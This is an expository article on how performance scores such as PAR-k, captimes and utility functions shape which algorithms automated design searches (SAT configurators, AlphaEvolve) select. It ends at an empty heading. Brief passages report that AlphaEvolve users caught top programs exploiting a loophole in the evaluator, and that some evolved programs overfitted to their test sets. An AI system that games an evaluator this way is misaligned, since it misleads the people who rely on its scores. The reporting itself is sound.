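# How the choice of performance score shapes which algorithms automated algorithm design selects

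## What automated algorithm design does and where the score enters

Automated algorithm design uses a computer search to find an algorithm for a given kind of problem, instead of having a person write and tune one by hand. The search tries many algorithms on test problems, gives each one a score, and keeps those with the best scores. D'Ambrosio, Frangioni and Liberti (2024), in *The Algorithm Configuration Problem*, trace the research back to 1976. Much of the work since then has adjusted the settings of existing programs. Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to write the algorithms themselves.

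### The loop and its formula

A delivery company plans its van routes every morning. One morning's list of addresses is an *instance*, or one problem to solve. The company's routing program has a few dozen settings, which an automated search can choose. Each combination of settings is a *candidate*, a term that covers any algorithm, parameter setting or program the search may select. An *evaluator*, which is ordinary code, runs a candidate and returns its *score*, the number the search uses to compare candidates. (Papers also call the score a performance metric, a cost metric or a fitness.) The search proposes some candidates, sends them to the evaluator, and uses the scores to propose new ones, mostly variations on the best so far. When the computing budget runs out, the company gets the candidate with the best score.

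Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Design of Metaheuristic Algorithms*, divide this process into four modules: the space of possible designs, the strategy that searches it, the evaluation of performance, and the target problem that supplies the instances. In slightly simplified notation, their statement of the task is to find

best candidate = arg max over A in S of E_i [ E_r [ P(A, i, r) ] ]

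Here S is the space of candidates, i is an instance from the distribution that the user will meet, and r stands for the random choices that many of these algorithms make during a run. P(A, i, r) is the result of one run of A on i. The inner E averages over repeated runs on an instance, and the outer E averages over instances. "Arg max" selects the candidate A that makes the whole expression largest. If lower values of P are better, as with running time, the search minimises instead.

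Nobody can compute this. The company does not know next year's addresses, and it could not run every candidate on all of them if it did. So designers take a finite training set of n instances, run each candidate m times on each, and in the simplest case maximise the plain average:

score(A) = (1 / nm) × the sum of P(A, i, j) over instances i = 1…n and runs j = 1…m

Testing a thousand candidates on fifty instances, with ten one-minute runs per instance, takes 500,000 minutes, or nearly a year on one machine. Some runs would also never end on their own. The evaluator therefore stops any run that reaches the *captime* (also called the cutoff time). A run stopped this way is a *capped run*, and its true running time stays unknown.

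A search that maximises the average score over the training set may not maximise the average that the user cares about. Zhao and colleagues recommend a final test on *held-out instances*, which the search has never used. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) took programs that four language-model systems had found for programming-contest problems and re-scored them on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on.

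### Three forms of the search

The oldest widely used form of automated algorithm design tunes the parameters of a solver, a general program for some class of problems. D'Ambrosio and colleagues give as examples the tuning tools of Gurobi and CPLEX, two commercial solvers for mathematical optimisation. Each tool runs the solver on a series of instances within a time limit, tries different settings, and stores the ones that do well. A program that searches for good parameter settings for another algorithm is called a *configurator*. It has to test settings by running the algorithm, because there is almost never a formula that links settings to performance. It cannot test every combination, because even twenty on/off switches give more than a million.

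*AutoOpt* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2022) describes configurators as differing mainly in how they choose which settings to try next. ParamILS makes small changes to the current best setting. SMAC fits a statistical model of performance and tries settings with good predicted performance. The configurator irace samples settings from a probability distribution and shifts that distribution towards the winners. All three limit how much evaluation they do. *Racing* drops a candidate once it has fallen clearly behind on the first few instances, and *capping* cuts a run short once it has taken too long to matter. Both methods depend on the score, because it determines which candidates are behind.

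A single tuned setting is a compromise across instances, and sometimes a poor one. D'Ambrosio and colleagues point out that one integer program (an optimisation problem with whole-number variables) can be hard because it has very few valid solutions, and another because it has very many of almost equal value. The remedy is to choose a solver for each instance. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites NGopt, a selector in the optimisation library Nevergrad that picks an optimiser from basic information about the problem. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as "design". D'Ambrosio and colleagues treat it as tuning with one parameter, the choice of algorithm. Zhao, Duan and colleagues set it apart because it only returns existing algorithms. The distinction hardly matters when choosing a score, since a selector also needs some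 measure of which solver did best on each instance.

In the newest form, a language model writes and revises the candidates as program code. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, made the approach widely known by finding new results on problems such as bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible. It evolved a single function of ten or twenty lines and needed millions of samples from the model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, edits whole files of hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples.

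### How AlphaEvolve works

To use AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user first writes a function called *evaluate*, which scores a program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. The user also supplies a complete starting program and marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The starting program can be very crude, with one-line functions that return a constant.

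AlphaEvolve then draws a parent program from its database, along with a few other programs as inspiration. A component called the prompt sampler puts these into a prompt with their scores, any background the user has provided, and a request for an improvement. A language model replies with edits, each pairing a stretch of existing code with its replacement. In the 2025 version, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro contributed occasional better ones. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the resulting child program through the evaluator. The user can order the tests by difficulty, so that only programs that pass the easy tests go on to those that need more computation.

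According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct child programs that score near the top of the ranking return to the database, where they can become parents. The database also keeps some variety, for instance in program length, so that the search does not settle on one idea too early. A candidate with a low score therefore loses its place in the final ranking, and the model cannot build on it.

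Novikov and colleagues' work on matrix multiplication shows how much thought can go into a score. They wanted procedures that multiply small matrices using as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible, and they used AlphaEvolve to evolve a search algorithm that looks for such procedures. The evaluator ran each version of the algorithm from several random starting points and recorded two things for each matrix size: the lowest count that the version reached, and the share of starts that reached it. The share matters because improvements in the count are rare. Without it, two versions that both reached 49 would tie, even if one did so from every start and the other from only one. The evaluator also rounded the entries of each solution to whole or half numbers, so that an approximate solution could not pass as exact. One evolved search found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices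 with 48 multiplications, where applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method recursively takes 49.

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing the score changes the kind of program AlphaEvolve finds. In search mode, each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, such as a dense packing, and its score is the quality of that object. This produced good objects, but the programs were hard to interpret. In generalizer mode, the score covers a range of problem sizes, so a program that works for only one size scores poorly. This mode was harder for AlphaEvolve, but it yielded general constructions, one of which inspired a separate paper by Terence Tao, one of the four researchers.

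By 2026 there are many systems of this type. Pelleriti and colleagues compared four (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve), which share the cycle of proposal, evaluation and feedback but steer it differently. GEPA, for example, has the model write down lessons in plain language, and EvoX changes its own search strategy during a run. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes using teams of agents and formal verification (machine-checked proof) to improve quantum algorithms. Google also offers AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists the language models, the program database and the prompt sampler as included. Customers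 have to build the evaluator themselves, because the right measure depends on their business.

Much of what looks like invention by a language model is parameter tuning, at least late in a run. When Pelleriti and colleagues labelled the edits in 121 runs, the most common kind was a change to a numerical setting. They also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their constants with a conventional optimiser, allowing 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the best score of the entire run. The best score alone does not show whether an improvement came from a new algorithm or from tuning.

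### The decisions inside the score

The P in the formula involves several choices, and changing any one of them can change which candidate wins. Suppose candidate A solves each of four instances in 20 seconds. Candidate B solves three of them in 2 seconds each but is still running on the fourth at the captime of 60 seconds. If the evaluator counts the capped run as 60 seconds, B averages 16.5 seconds and beats A. If the evaluator raises the captime to 120 seconds and B still doesn't finish, B averages 31.5 seconds and loses. If the evaluator leaves out unfinished runs, B averages 2 seconds and wins by a factor of ten.

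| Decision | A setting from practice | Taken up under |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator measures | Fewest multiplications reached (Novikov and colleagues) | Scores based on running time; Scores based on solution quality; Cheap stand-ins for practical performance |
| The captime | 100 seconds per program (Georgiev and colleagues) | Scores based on running time; Deriving the score from what the user needs |
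| The number of runs | Several random starts per matrix size (Novikov and colleagues) | Selecting the best of many on a noisy score |
| The treatment of failures | Minus infinity for an illegal construction, an option that Georgiev and colleagues mention | Scores based on running time; Candidates that exploit the evaluator |
| The combination across instances | Mean over five instances of each problem (Huang and colleagues) | Combining results across instances and goals |

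Software often comes with defaults for some of these, and a designer who never looks at them has still chosen them.

### Why the score matters more than in manual design

People compared algorithms long before they automated the search for them, and rough scores were often good enough. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022) explains why automated design needs a more careful choice of score. A practitioner choosing between two solvers hardly needs a score, because she can run both and see how long each takes on which problems before deciding. The organisers of a solver competition have to announce a rule beforehand, but they can change it the next year if it produces a strange winner, although one competition, at the 2022 Mixed Integer Programming Workshop, instead had a jury of researchers rank the entries.

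An automated search cannot wait for anyone's judgement, because it needs a number for every candidate before it can propose the next one. Someone must therefore fix the score in advance. The second part of the argument concerns oversight: the space of candidates is so large that an expert is unlikely to go through it to check that the search has not passed over a better algorithm. (Graham and colleagues go on to derive, from axioms about preferences, what form a score for running time must take.)

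At least in the language-model systems, the score is fixed in advance only for the length of a run, and a project may contain dozens of runs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who set up more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, but its users did so constantly, typically by starting a short run, watching the results, and restarting with a revised score. One of them was looking for a small set of hyperplanes, flat cuts through a high-dimensional shape, that together slice all of its edges. The search made no progress because the score gave no credit for coming close. The mathematician asked for partial credit, but worried that a 99% solution can be very different from a complete one, and a member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a heavy penalty for missed edges.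 Being able to revise the score between runs weakens the first part of the argument for users who can restart, but much less for a company that tunes its solver once and then uses the result for years.

The point about oversight has held up better, and newer systems strengthen it. A single AlphaEvolve run can generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long, and Bäuerle and colleagues concluded that there was little value in showing them all to a person. Their users mostly watched the chart of best scores and looked at pictures of the leading constructions. These checks can reveal a score that rewards the wrong thing, because the evidence is at the top of the ranking. Users did catch leading programs that had exploited a loophole in the evaluator. But the checks miss good candidates that the score undervalues, because those are among the thousands of programs nobody opens.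 No one then has a reason to revise the score.

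## Scores based on running time, and how they disagree

Some programs always return a correct answer if they run for long enough, so users compare them by how long they take. Solvers for Boolean satisfiability (SAT) are the standard example. Given a logical formula, a SAT solver either finds true-or-false values for the variables that make the formula true or shows that none exist. Engineers use these solvers to check hardware and software, and researchers have held competitions between them since the early 1990s.

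For a candidate of this kind, the evaluator records one running time per instance, or notes that the run reached the captime. A score reduces these results to a single number. Several scores are common, and each can rank a different candidate best.

### The common scores

The *mean running time* is the total time divided by the number of instances. It is the average time a user spends per instance if every run continues to the end. If even one run is capped, the mean is unknown.

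The *capped mean* gets round this by entering the captime for each capped run. But then a run that failed at 100 seconds counts almost the same as one that succeeded at 99. *Penalised average runtime*, or PAR-k, makes failure cost more by entering k times the captime:

PAR-k = (total time of finished runs + k × captime × number of capped runs) / number of instances

PAR-1 is the capped mean, and PAR-2 and PAR-10 are the most widely used versions. As k in PAR-k rises, solving one more instance counts for more relative to speed on the others.

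The *number solved* counts the finished runs, regardless of speed. A candidate that finishes every instance just before the captime ties with one that finishes them all instantly.

The *median* is the running time in the middle of the sorted list. It does not depend on how slow the slower half is, so a candidate can fail on almost half of its instances without affecting it. The *geometric mean* is the nth root of the product of the n running times. Halving any one of them improves it by the same factor, so cutting an easy instance from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 counts as much as cutting a hard one from 100 seconds to 50. The geometric mean also needs some value for capped runs, and the simplest choice is the captime.

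### Three candidates under the same captime

Suppose three candidates, P, Q and R, each run on ten instances with a captime of 100 seconds. P solves nine instances in 1 second each and times out on the tenth. Q solves all ten in 30 seconds each. R solves eight in 0.1 seconds each and times out on the other two.

| Score | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean running time (s) | unknown, at least 10.9 | 30 | unknown, at least 20.08 | unknown |
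| Number solved | 9 | 10 | 8 | Q |
| Median (s) | 1 | 30 | 0.1 | R |
| Geometric mean, capped runs entered as 100 s | 1.58 | 30 | 0.40 | R |
| Capped mean, or PAR-1 (s) | 10.9 | 30 | 20.08 | P |
| PAR-2 (s) | 20.9 | 30 | 40.08 | P |
| PAR-10 (s) | 100.9 | 30 | 200.08 | Q |

Each candidate wins under two of the scores, although the runs are the same in every row.

Although R solves the fewest instances, a heavier penalty would hardly hurt it under the geometric mean. R is ten times as fast as P on eight instances, which outweighs its one extra failure unless the evaluator counts each capped run as more than 100 million seconds, or about three years.

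Whether P or Q scores better depends on k. P's PAR-k is 0.9 + 10k and Q's is always 30, so P scores better when k is below about 2.9 and Q does when k is above that. The customary values of k are 2 and 10, so a designer using PAR-2 gets P, which fails on one instance in ten, while one using PAR-10 gets Q, which is thirty times slower than P on most instances.

The captime matters just as much. If the designer cuts it to 20 seconds, perhaps to save computing time, Q solves no instances in time and its PAR-10 becomes 200. P scores 20.9 and R scores 40.08, so P now wins even under PAR-10. Q ranks last, and the results don't show that it is the only candidate that can solve every instance when given more time.

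Here, changing the captime changes both the penalty for a failed run and which runs fail. P's one failure counts as 200 seconds under both PAR-2 with a captime of 100 seconds and PAR-10 with a captime of 20 seconds, so P scores 20.9 under both. Q scores much worse with the shorter captime because more of its runs fail.

### Two thought experiments about the mean

Graham and colleagues argue that the true mean running time is often the wrong goal, even for a designer with unlimited computing time to measure it. In their first example, one solver handles 99 out of 100 problems in a second each, then runs for 10 days on the last problem without solving it. Another solver runs for 10 days on each of the 100 problems and solves none. They expect most readers to strongly prefer the first solver.

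The mean gives no basis for that preference, because nobody knows how long the unfinished runs would have taken. The second solver might have needed just over 10 days per problem, while the first might have needed 100 years for its last problem. The first solver's mean would then be about a year, which is worse than the second's. If a bug keeps both solvers' long runs from ever ending, both means are infinite and the solvers tie.

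People can choose anyway because the harm from a long run is limited. A run that would take a trillion years is no worse than one that would take a thousand, since someone will stop both. A delivery company, for example, has to send out its drivers at some point with whatever routes it has. With a captime of 10 days, the first solver has a capped mean of about 2.4 hours and the second has one of 10 days, so capping favours the first. Graham and colleagues accept that a capped or penalised mean probably matches people's preferences here.

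Their second example is harder on capping. They call it the St. Petersburg algorithm, after a famous gamble with an infinite expected payout. Half of its runs take 2 seconds, a quarter take 4, an eighth take 8, and so on, with the time doubling and the probability halving at each step. Its mean is

2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. Yet it finishes within a minute about 97% of the time, and many users would be happy with it.

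Now suppose that the captime is a power of two, and that a run which would end exactly at the captime counts as capped. Each possible running time below the captime adds 1 to the mean, and there are log₂(captime) − 1 of them. The chance of a capped run is 2/captime, and each one costs k × captime, which adds 2k. So

PAR-k = log₂(captime) + 2k − 1

| Captime | Share solved | Capped mean (s) | PAR-2 (s) | PAR-10 (s) |
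|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 s | 96.9% | 7 | 9 | 25 |
| 1,024 s (17 minutes) | 99.8% | 11 | 13 | 29 |
| 1,048,576 s (12 days) | 99.9998% | 21 | 23 | 39 |

The St. Petersburg algorithm's score does not converge as the captime grows. Under PAR-2, the algorithm beats a rival that takes exactly 12 seconds on every instance when the captime is 64 seconds, but loses to it when the captime is 1,024 seconds. Graham and colleagues conclude that there is no correct captime for such an algorithm, because choosing the captime amounts to choosing its score.

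But raising the captime from about a minute to 12 days only triples the capped mean, so it can reverse a comparison only when the other algorithm's score is between one and three times the original mean.

Aiming for a low mean also affects how a search uses its computing time. Leyton-Brown, in *Algorithm Synthesis with Theoretical Guarantees*, lists six configurators from 2017 to 2023 that come with mathematical guarantees about the capped mean of the setting they return. All six spend a lot of time making sure that the best settings don't occasionally run for very long. Leyton-Brown asks whether this is a good use of the search. It mostly isn't for users who would stop such long runs anyway.

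### How the SAT competitions changed their scoring

SAT competition organisers have chosen between these scores for more than thirty years. According to Graham and colleagues, the earliest competitions used average running time, and those in the early 2000s used a variant of the share of runs that finish.

In 2005 the organisers adopted a "purse" system designed by Allen Van Gelder. The solvers that solved an instance shared its prize, and solvers could win further prizes for speed and for solving instances from many families. A solver therefore earned most on instances that its rivals could not solve. This rewarded new ideas, since a solver with an unusual method may do well where established ones fail.

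*The SAT 2009 competition results* (Le Berre, Roussel and colleagues, 2009) lists three drawbacks of the purse system: it was hard to check and understand, it perhaps gave too much weight to unusual solvers, and a solver's score depended on which others had entered, so a third solver could reverse the order of two others just by taking part. The SAT Competition (2009) proposed that a score should depend only on the instances, the time and memory limits, and the hardware. Anyone could then run a new solver and compare it with the published results.

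That still left several candidates for the new score, and the organisers illustrated the dilemma with an example. Two solvers solve the same 100 instances, one in 1,000 seconds in total and the other in 100. The second is clearly better, but the comparison is harder if the slower one also solves one extra instance. The organisers thought there was probably no single answer, and that it depended on the user's application. They put the question to a vote among the competitors.

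Nine voted to rank solvers by the number of instances solved, with total time as the tie-breaker. Four voted for Marijn Heule's proposal, which adds up running times, penalises each timeout, and adds a further penalty for every family of instances in which the solver solves none. Three voted for total time with only the timeout penalty. The winning rule took effect that year, and under it a solver that solves fewer instances than another always ranks lower, however fast it is.

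The spread of parallel solvers, which use several processor cores at once, made it less clear how to measure running time. The rules of the 2011 SAT Competition set up two rankings. One used wall-clock time, the time that passes for the user, and the organisers expected parallel solvers to do better in it. The other used CPU time, which adds up the time spent by all the cores and favours solvers that use them efficiently.

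The 2026 results show how far CPU time and wall-clock time can diverge. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group that competed, says the main-track winner solved 276 instances with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. The winner of the parallel track solved 300 within 1,000 seconds on 32 cores, and the same group's solver in the cloud track solved 301 within 200 seconds on 800 cores. The cloud solver had the shortest wall-clock limit but could use up to 160,000 core-seconds per instance, against 5,000 in the main track. Scoring candidates on CPU time probably makes sense for anyone who pays for computing by the hour, while wall-clock time suits anyone with a deadline.

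The competition uses PAR-2 in 2026, as it already did in 2021. This is the option that got three votes in 2009, with the penalty set to 2. Solvers in the main track have a limit of 5,000 seconds, according to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, and those in the parallel track have 1,000 seconds of wall-clock time. The 2026 page defines the score as a sum, while the SAT Competition (2025) defined it as an average, but the ranking is the same either way because every solver in a track runs on the same instances.

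The 2026 competition also has separate prizes for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which are subject to the same rules and limits as other solvers. A team that wants to win one of these prizes has a strong reason to use PAR-2 with a captime of 5,000 seconds as the score in its own search, even if that score doesn't suit the solver's eventual users.

### What happens to real rankings

Solvers P, Q and R were invented so that the scores would rank them as differently as possible. The scores rank real solvers more consistently, at least for first place. To help competitors decide how to vote, the 2009 organisers scored the 2007 solvers in ten ways on three sets of instances. The first set has 201 instances, with a time limit of 1,200 seconds per instance.

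| Score on the first set | Winner | Number it solved |
|---|---|---|
| Number solved | minisat | 71 |
| Total time, with a penalty of 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 | minisat | 71 |
| Total logarithm of time, with a penalty of 10, 100 or 1,000 | SATzilla FULL | 69 |
| Total logarithm of time, with a penalty of 10,000 | minisat | 71 |
| Purse | TTS | 37 |

Total time with a penalty of 10 ranks solvers in the same order as PAR-10. On this set, that penalty and the three larger ones all rank the 43 entries in the same order as the number of instances solved. Summing logarithms is equivalent to using a geometric mean, and it favours SATzilla for being faster on instances that both solvers can solve. The purse system gave first place to a solver that solved barely half as many instances as minisat.

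The logarithmic scores in the organisers' table contain an error. They use base-10 logarithms for solved instances but the natural logarithm of the time limit for unsolved ones, which penalises each failure much more heavily than the published formula does. Under the formula as written, SATzilla would stay ahead of minisat at all four penalties.

The same data show that leaving out unfinished runs can be misleading. Hybrid1 had the lowest average time on the instances it solved, at 29 seconds, but it solved only 8 of the 201 instances.

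On the second set, the solver Rsat solved the most instances and came first under the purse and every penalised score. On the third, one solver came first under every score except the purse, under which gnovelty+ came first despite solving 28 fewer instances. So a solver that is well ahead tends to win under any reasonable score, and most of the disagreement comes from the purse and the logarithms.

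In more recent results, first place also stays the same under both scores, but the lower ranks change more. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) compares solvers for a relative of SAT in which the constraints are weighted sums of true-or-false variables. It switched to PAR-2 in 2026 after years of ranking by number solved, and its rules keep the old score as a secondary ranking. Local-PB came first in both main tracks under both scores.

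In the optimisation track, however, UWrMaxSat-SCIP came second under PAR-2 with 348 of 585 instances solved, while a hybrid solver by Yujiao Zhao, Yujie Yuan and Yiyuan Wang came sixth with 354. An earlier version of the hybrid ranked third by number solved but tenth under PAR-2.

The published totals show why. The time limit was 3,600 seconds, so each failure added 7,200 seconds to a solver's total. UWrMaxSat-SCIP took about 149 seconds on average for the instances it solved, and the sixth-placed hybrid took about 703. The hybrid avoided 43,200 seconds in penalties by solving six more instances, but it took about 197,000 seconds longer in total on the instances it solved. It would overtake UWrMaxSat-SCIP once k exceeded about 9.1. Under PAR-10 the hybrid would have come second, so the disagreement illustrated by P and Q also occurs between real solvers.

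The organisers' own advice at the end of their slides is "don't take the rankings too seriously!"

In the 2023 version of their paper, Graham and colleagues test a wider range of scores. They ranked the solvers in the parallel track of the 2021 SAT Competition under several utility functions, each describing how the value of an answer falls as the user waits. Each function gave a different top three.

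They also ran an experiment closer to automated design, using existing measurements of 972 randomly chosen settings of minisat on 20,118 instances. For each of four utility functions, they found the best setting and checked how well it did under the other three. A setting chosen with the wrong function often lost a substantial share of the available value. Their functions differ from one another more than PAR-2 differs from PAR-10, so the losses from a poorly chosen k may well be smaller. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that the score changes which setting a search returns, and that the user can lose value as a result.

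Automated search is probably more sensitive to the choice of score than these competitions are. Competing solvers come from different teams and often differ a great deal, so the best one may be clearly ahead. A search mostly compares small variations on one good candidate, so a modest change in k or the captime can decide which one it keeps.

### The case for and against PAR-k

PAR-k has advantages as a default. It can be computed in one line of code, each candidate's score does not depend on the other candidates, and others can reproduce it on similar hardware. It rewards both solving instances and solving them quickly.

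The score can also express different preferences, depending on k. At k = 1 it is the capped mean. Once k is at least the number of instances, it ranks candidates in the same order as the 2009 SAT rule, because a single failure then adds more to the total than a candidate could save on all the other instances. Most users want a compromise between the two, which values in between provide.

The main objection is that the definition doesn't specify which k to use. Graham and colleagues call k an arbitrary parameter, and Leyton-Brown notes that relative rankings depend critically on both k and the captime.

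They also point out that when k is above 1, a candidate's score can improve just because the captime went up. For example, Q's PAR-10 falls from 200 to 30 when the captime rises from 20 seconds to 100. PAR-k scores from two experiments with different captimes are therefore not comparable, even if k is the same.

The choice of k can affect which solvers are eligible to win a competition, as well as how they rank. In SMT-COMP (2026), a competition for solvers that extend SAT to arithmetic and other theories, a solver built on someone else's solver can win a division only if it improves on the original's PAR-2 score by at least 10%. Suppose the original solves 90 of 100 instances in 100 seconds each and times out on the rest at 1,000 seconds. A new version halves all the solving times but solves no additional instances. Its PAR-2 score falls from 290 to 245, or about 16%, so it is eligible to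 win. Under PAR-10, the score would fall from 1,090 to 1,045, or about 4%, and the new version would be ineligible.

Graham and colleagues' deeper criticism of the capped mean is that it scores runs as if computing cost money and the answer were worth nothing. A run that fails at the captime counts as one captime, which is exactly the computing time it used. They find this scoring absurd, since nobody would run the solver if its answer were worthless.

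The same reasoning gives k a meaning. PAR-k counts a failure as k captimes although the run used only one, which implies that an answer is worth the other k − 1 captimes of computing. For the SAT Competition's main track, this implied value is 5,000 seconds under PAR-2 and would be 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours, under PAR-10. A designer can at least ask whether the value is roughly right for the application, and adjust k if it isn't. Raising the captime also raises the implied value unless the designer lowers k to match.

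Checking how much the choice matters takes little computation if the evaluator stores individual running times as well as the score. Rescoring old runs under a different k or a lower captime requires no new runs, but a higher captime does. However, the check only covers candidates that the search ran on enough instances. A search guided by PAR-2 may have dropped a candidate like Q after a few instances, leaving too few runs for the check.

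## Deriving the score from what the user needs

Choosing k in PAR-k amounts to guessing how many captimes an answer is worth. A designer can also specify that value directly as a *utility function* u(t) of the waiting time t, which falls from 1 for an instant answer to 0 for one too late to use. A candidate's score is then its average utility over runs and instances.

### Six axioms and a theorem

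Averaging utility needs a justification, since a designer could instead use the median utility or the worst. In *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2023) rely on a theorem they had proved shortly before, which adapts a 1940s result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between gambles. An algorithm whose running time varies is also a gamble, but its outcomes are running times instead of amounts of money.

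The theorem concerns a user who compares algorithms under a known captime, or under known probabilities for different captimes. It assumes six things about the user's preferences:

- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Monotonicity: between two lotteries over the same two algorithms, the user prefers the one with the higher chance of the better algorithm.
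- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the user swaps each possible outcome of an algorithm for a lottery that is equally good, the result is as good as the original algorithm.
- Eagerness: a faster run is at least as good as a slower one.
- Relevance: a run that finishes before the captime is strictly better than one that doesn't.

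A user with such preferences ranks algorithms by the expected value of some utility function. The function equals 1 for an instant answer, never rises with time, stays above 0 until the captime and is 0 from then on. Only one function fits a given user, apart from a change of scale.

The proof builds the function u from the user's choices. Suppose the captime is 60 seconds. The best outcome is an instant answer, and the worst is a run that finds nothing in 60 seconds. By eagerness, an answer after 20 seconds lies between them. By continuity, some lottery between the best and worst outcomes is as good as the 20-second answer, and by monotonicity there is only one. If that lottery gives the instant answer with probability 0.8, then u(20) = 0.8.

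Suppose algorithm A takes 20 seconds on half of its runs and times out on the rest. By independence, the user can swap each 20-second run for its equivalent lottery, so A is as good as a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of an instant answer and a timeout otherwise. If B always takes 50 seconds and u(50) = 0.3, then B is as good as a 0.3 chance of an instant answer and a timeout otherwise. The two lotteries have the same outcomes, so by monotonicity the user prefers A. The probabilities 0.4 and 0.3 are the algorithms' average utilities.

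PAR-k fits this form. Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025) point out in *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* that it ranks candidates in the same order as the utility function 1 − t / (k × captime), with 0 for capped runs. An answer just before the captime is worth half as much as an instant one under PAR-2, and 90% as much under PAR-10. Under both, an answer after the captime is worth nothing. The uncapped mean does not fit, because it puts no limit on how bad a single run can be.

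The independence axiom, which turns the score into an average, is the most disputed. Maurice Allais published the standard counterexample in 1953, and it carries over to running times. Solver X always answers in an hour. Solver Y answers in an hour 89% of the time, instantly 10% of the time, and never in the remaining 1%. A cautious user may well choose X. If the 89% that the two have in common become failures, X answers in an hour 11% of the time, Y answers instantly 10% of the time, and otherwise both fail. Since failure is now likely either way, the same user may choose Y. No utility function allows both choices, because in both cases X is better only if 0.11 × u(1 hour) is greater than 0.10 × u(0).

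The three researchers claim only that the axiom is more plausible here than with money, not that everyone obeys it. Many known violations come from people trying to avoid the worst outcome, and a user can stop a run that is going badly, whereas an investor cannot undo a loss. This argument is reasonable for someone who mainly fears wasting computing time, but it is weaker for a delivery company that must have routes by six in the morning, because stopping the run doesn't produce any routes. Such a company could also require any acceptable candidate to solve a minimum share of instances.

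### Writing the function

The simplest case is a fixed deadline, where all answers before it are equally good and later ones are useless. The utility function then drops from 1 to 0 at the deadline, and the score is the share of instances solved by that time. Ranking algorithms by the number of instances solved is therefore right for users with such a deadline.

For a user who pays for computing, the natural score is average profit. Suppose an answer is worth v, computing costs c per hour, and the user stops each run after h hours. A run that finishes after t hours earns v − ct, and a run that fails loses ch. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, this is

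u(t) = 1 − ct / (v + ch) for runs that finish, and 0 for runs that fail.

This is PAR-k with k = 1 + v / (ch), so a user who knows the prices can calculate k. If an answer is worth $50, computing costs $2 an hour and the captime is 10 hours, k is 3.5.

Leyton-Brown gives a simpler function for this case, 1 − ct/v, and stops each run once its cost reaches the value of the answer. At these prices, that sets the captime at 25 hours, and a failed run loses $50. The function still scores a failed run 0, the same as a run that breaks even, which can reverse a ranking. A solver that always takes 24 hours earns $2 per run, while one that takes 10 hours half the time and otherwise fails loses $10 per run on average. The function scores the profitable solver 0.04 and the loss-making one 0.3.

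Often the user doesn't know when the deadline will be. A client may ask for the answer at any time, or a machine may fail. If all answers that arrive before the deadline are equally good, u(t) is the probability that the deadline comes later than t. This settles the earlier choice between the solver that fails on one problem in 100 and the one that solves none within 10 days. Leyton-Brown notes that the first is better if the user always has at least a second and there is even a 1% chance of having less than 10 days.

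A company with records of past deadlines can estimate these probabilities from them. When there are no records, Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden suggest the *principle of maximum entropy*, which selects the most spread-out distribution that agrees with what the user knows, and so assumes the least beyond that. The measure of spread is the entropy, −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx, where f is the probability density of the deadline x.

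Maximising the entropy under constraints has a simple result. The logarithm of f must be a constant plus a multiple of each quantity whose average the user knows:

- If the user knows only that the deadline falls between 0 and some limit, ln f is constant over that range, so f is uniform.
- If the user knows the average deadline, ln f is a straight line in x, so f is exponential.
- If the user knows a minimum and the deadline's typical order of magnitude, meaning the average of ln x, then ln f is a straight line in ln x. This makes f a power law, known as a Pareto distribution.

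The chance that the deadline is still to come gives the utility function in each case. In the table, T is 24 hours.

| What the user knows | u(t) | After 12 hours | After 48 hours | After 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deadline is at most T | 1 − t/T, then 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The deadline is T on average | e^(−t/T) | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.00005 |
| The deadline is at least T, and ln(deadline/T) is 1 on average | 1 up to T, then T/t | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

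With the Pareto function in the last row, once the time exceeds T, each doubling of it halves the utility, so very late answers keep some value. With the exponential function, every additional 24 hours cuts the utility by 63%.

The principle can't make up for a wrong premise, and the result depends on which fact the user starts from. Someone who says "about a day" may mean any of the three rows. (Utility functions can also take account of how good a solution is, which "Combining results across instances and goals" covers.)

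### How much the constant matters

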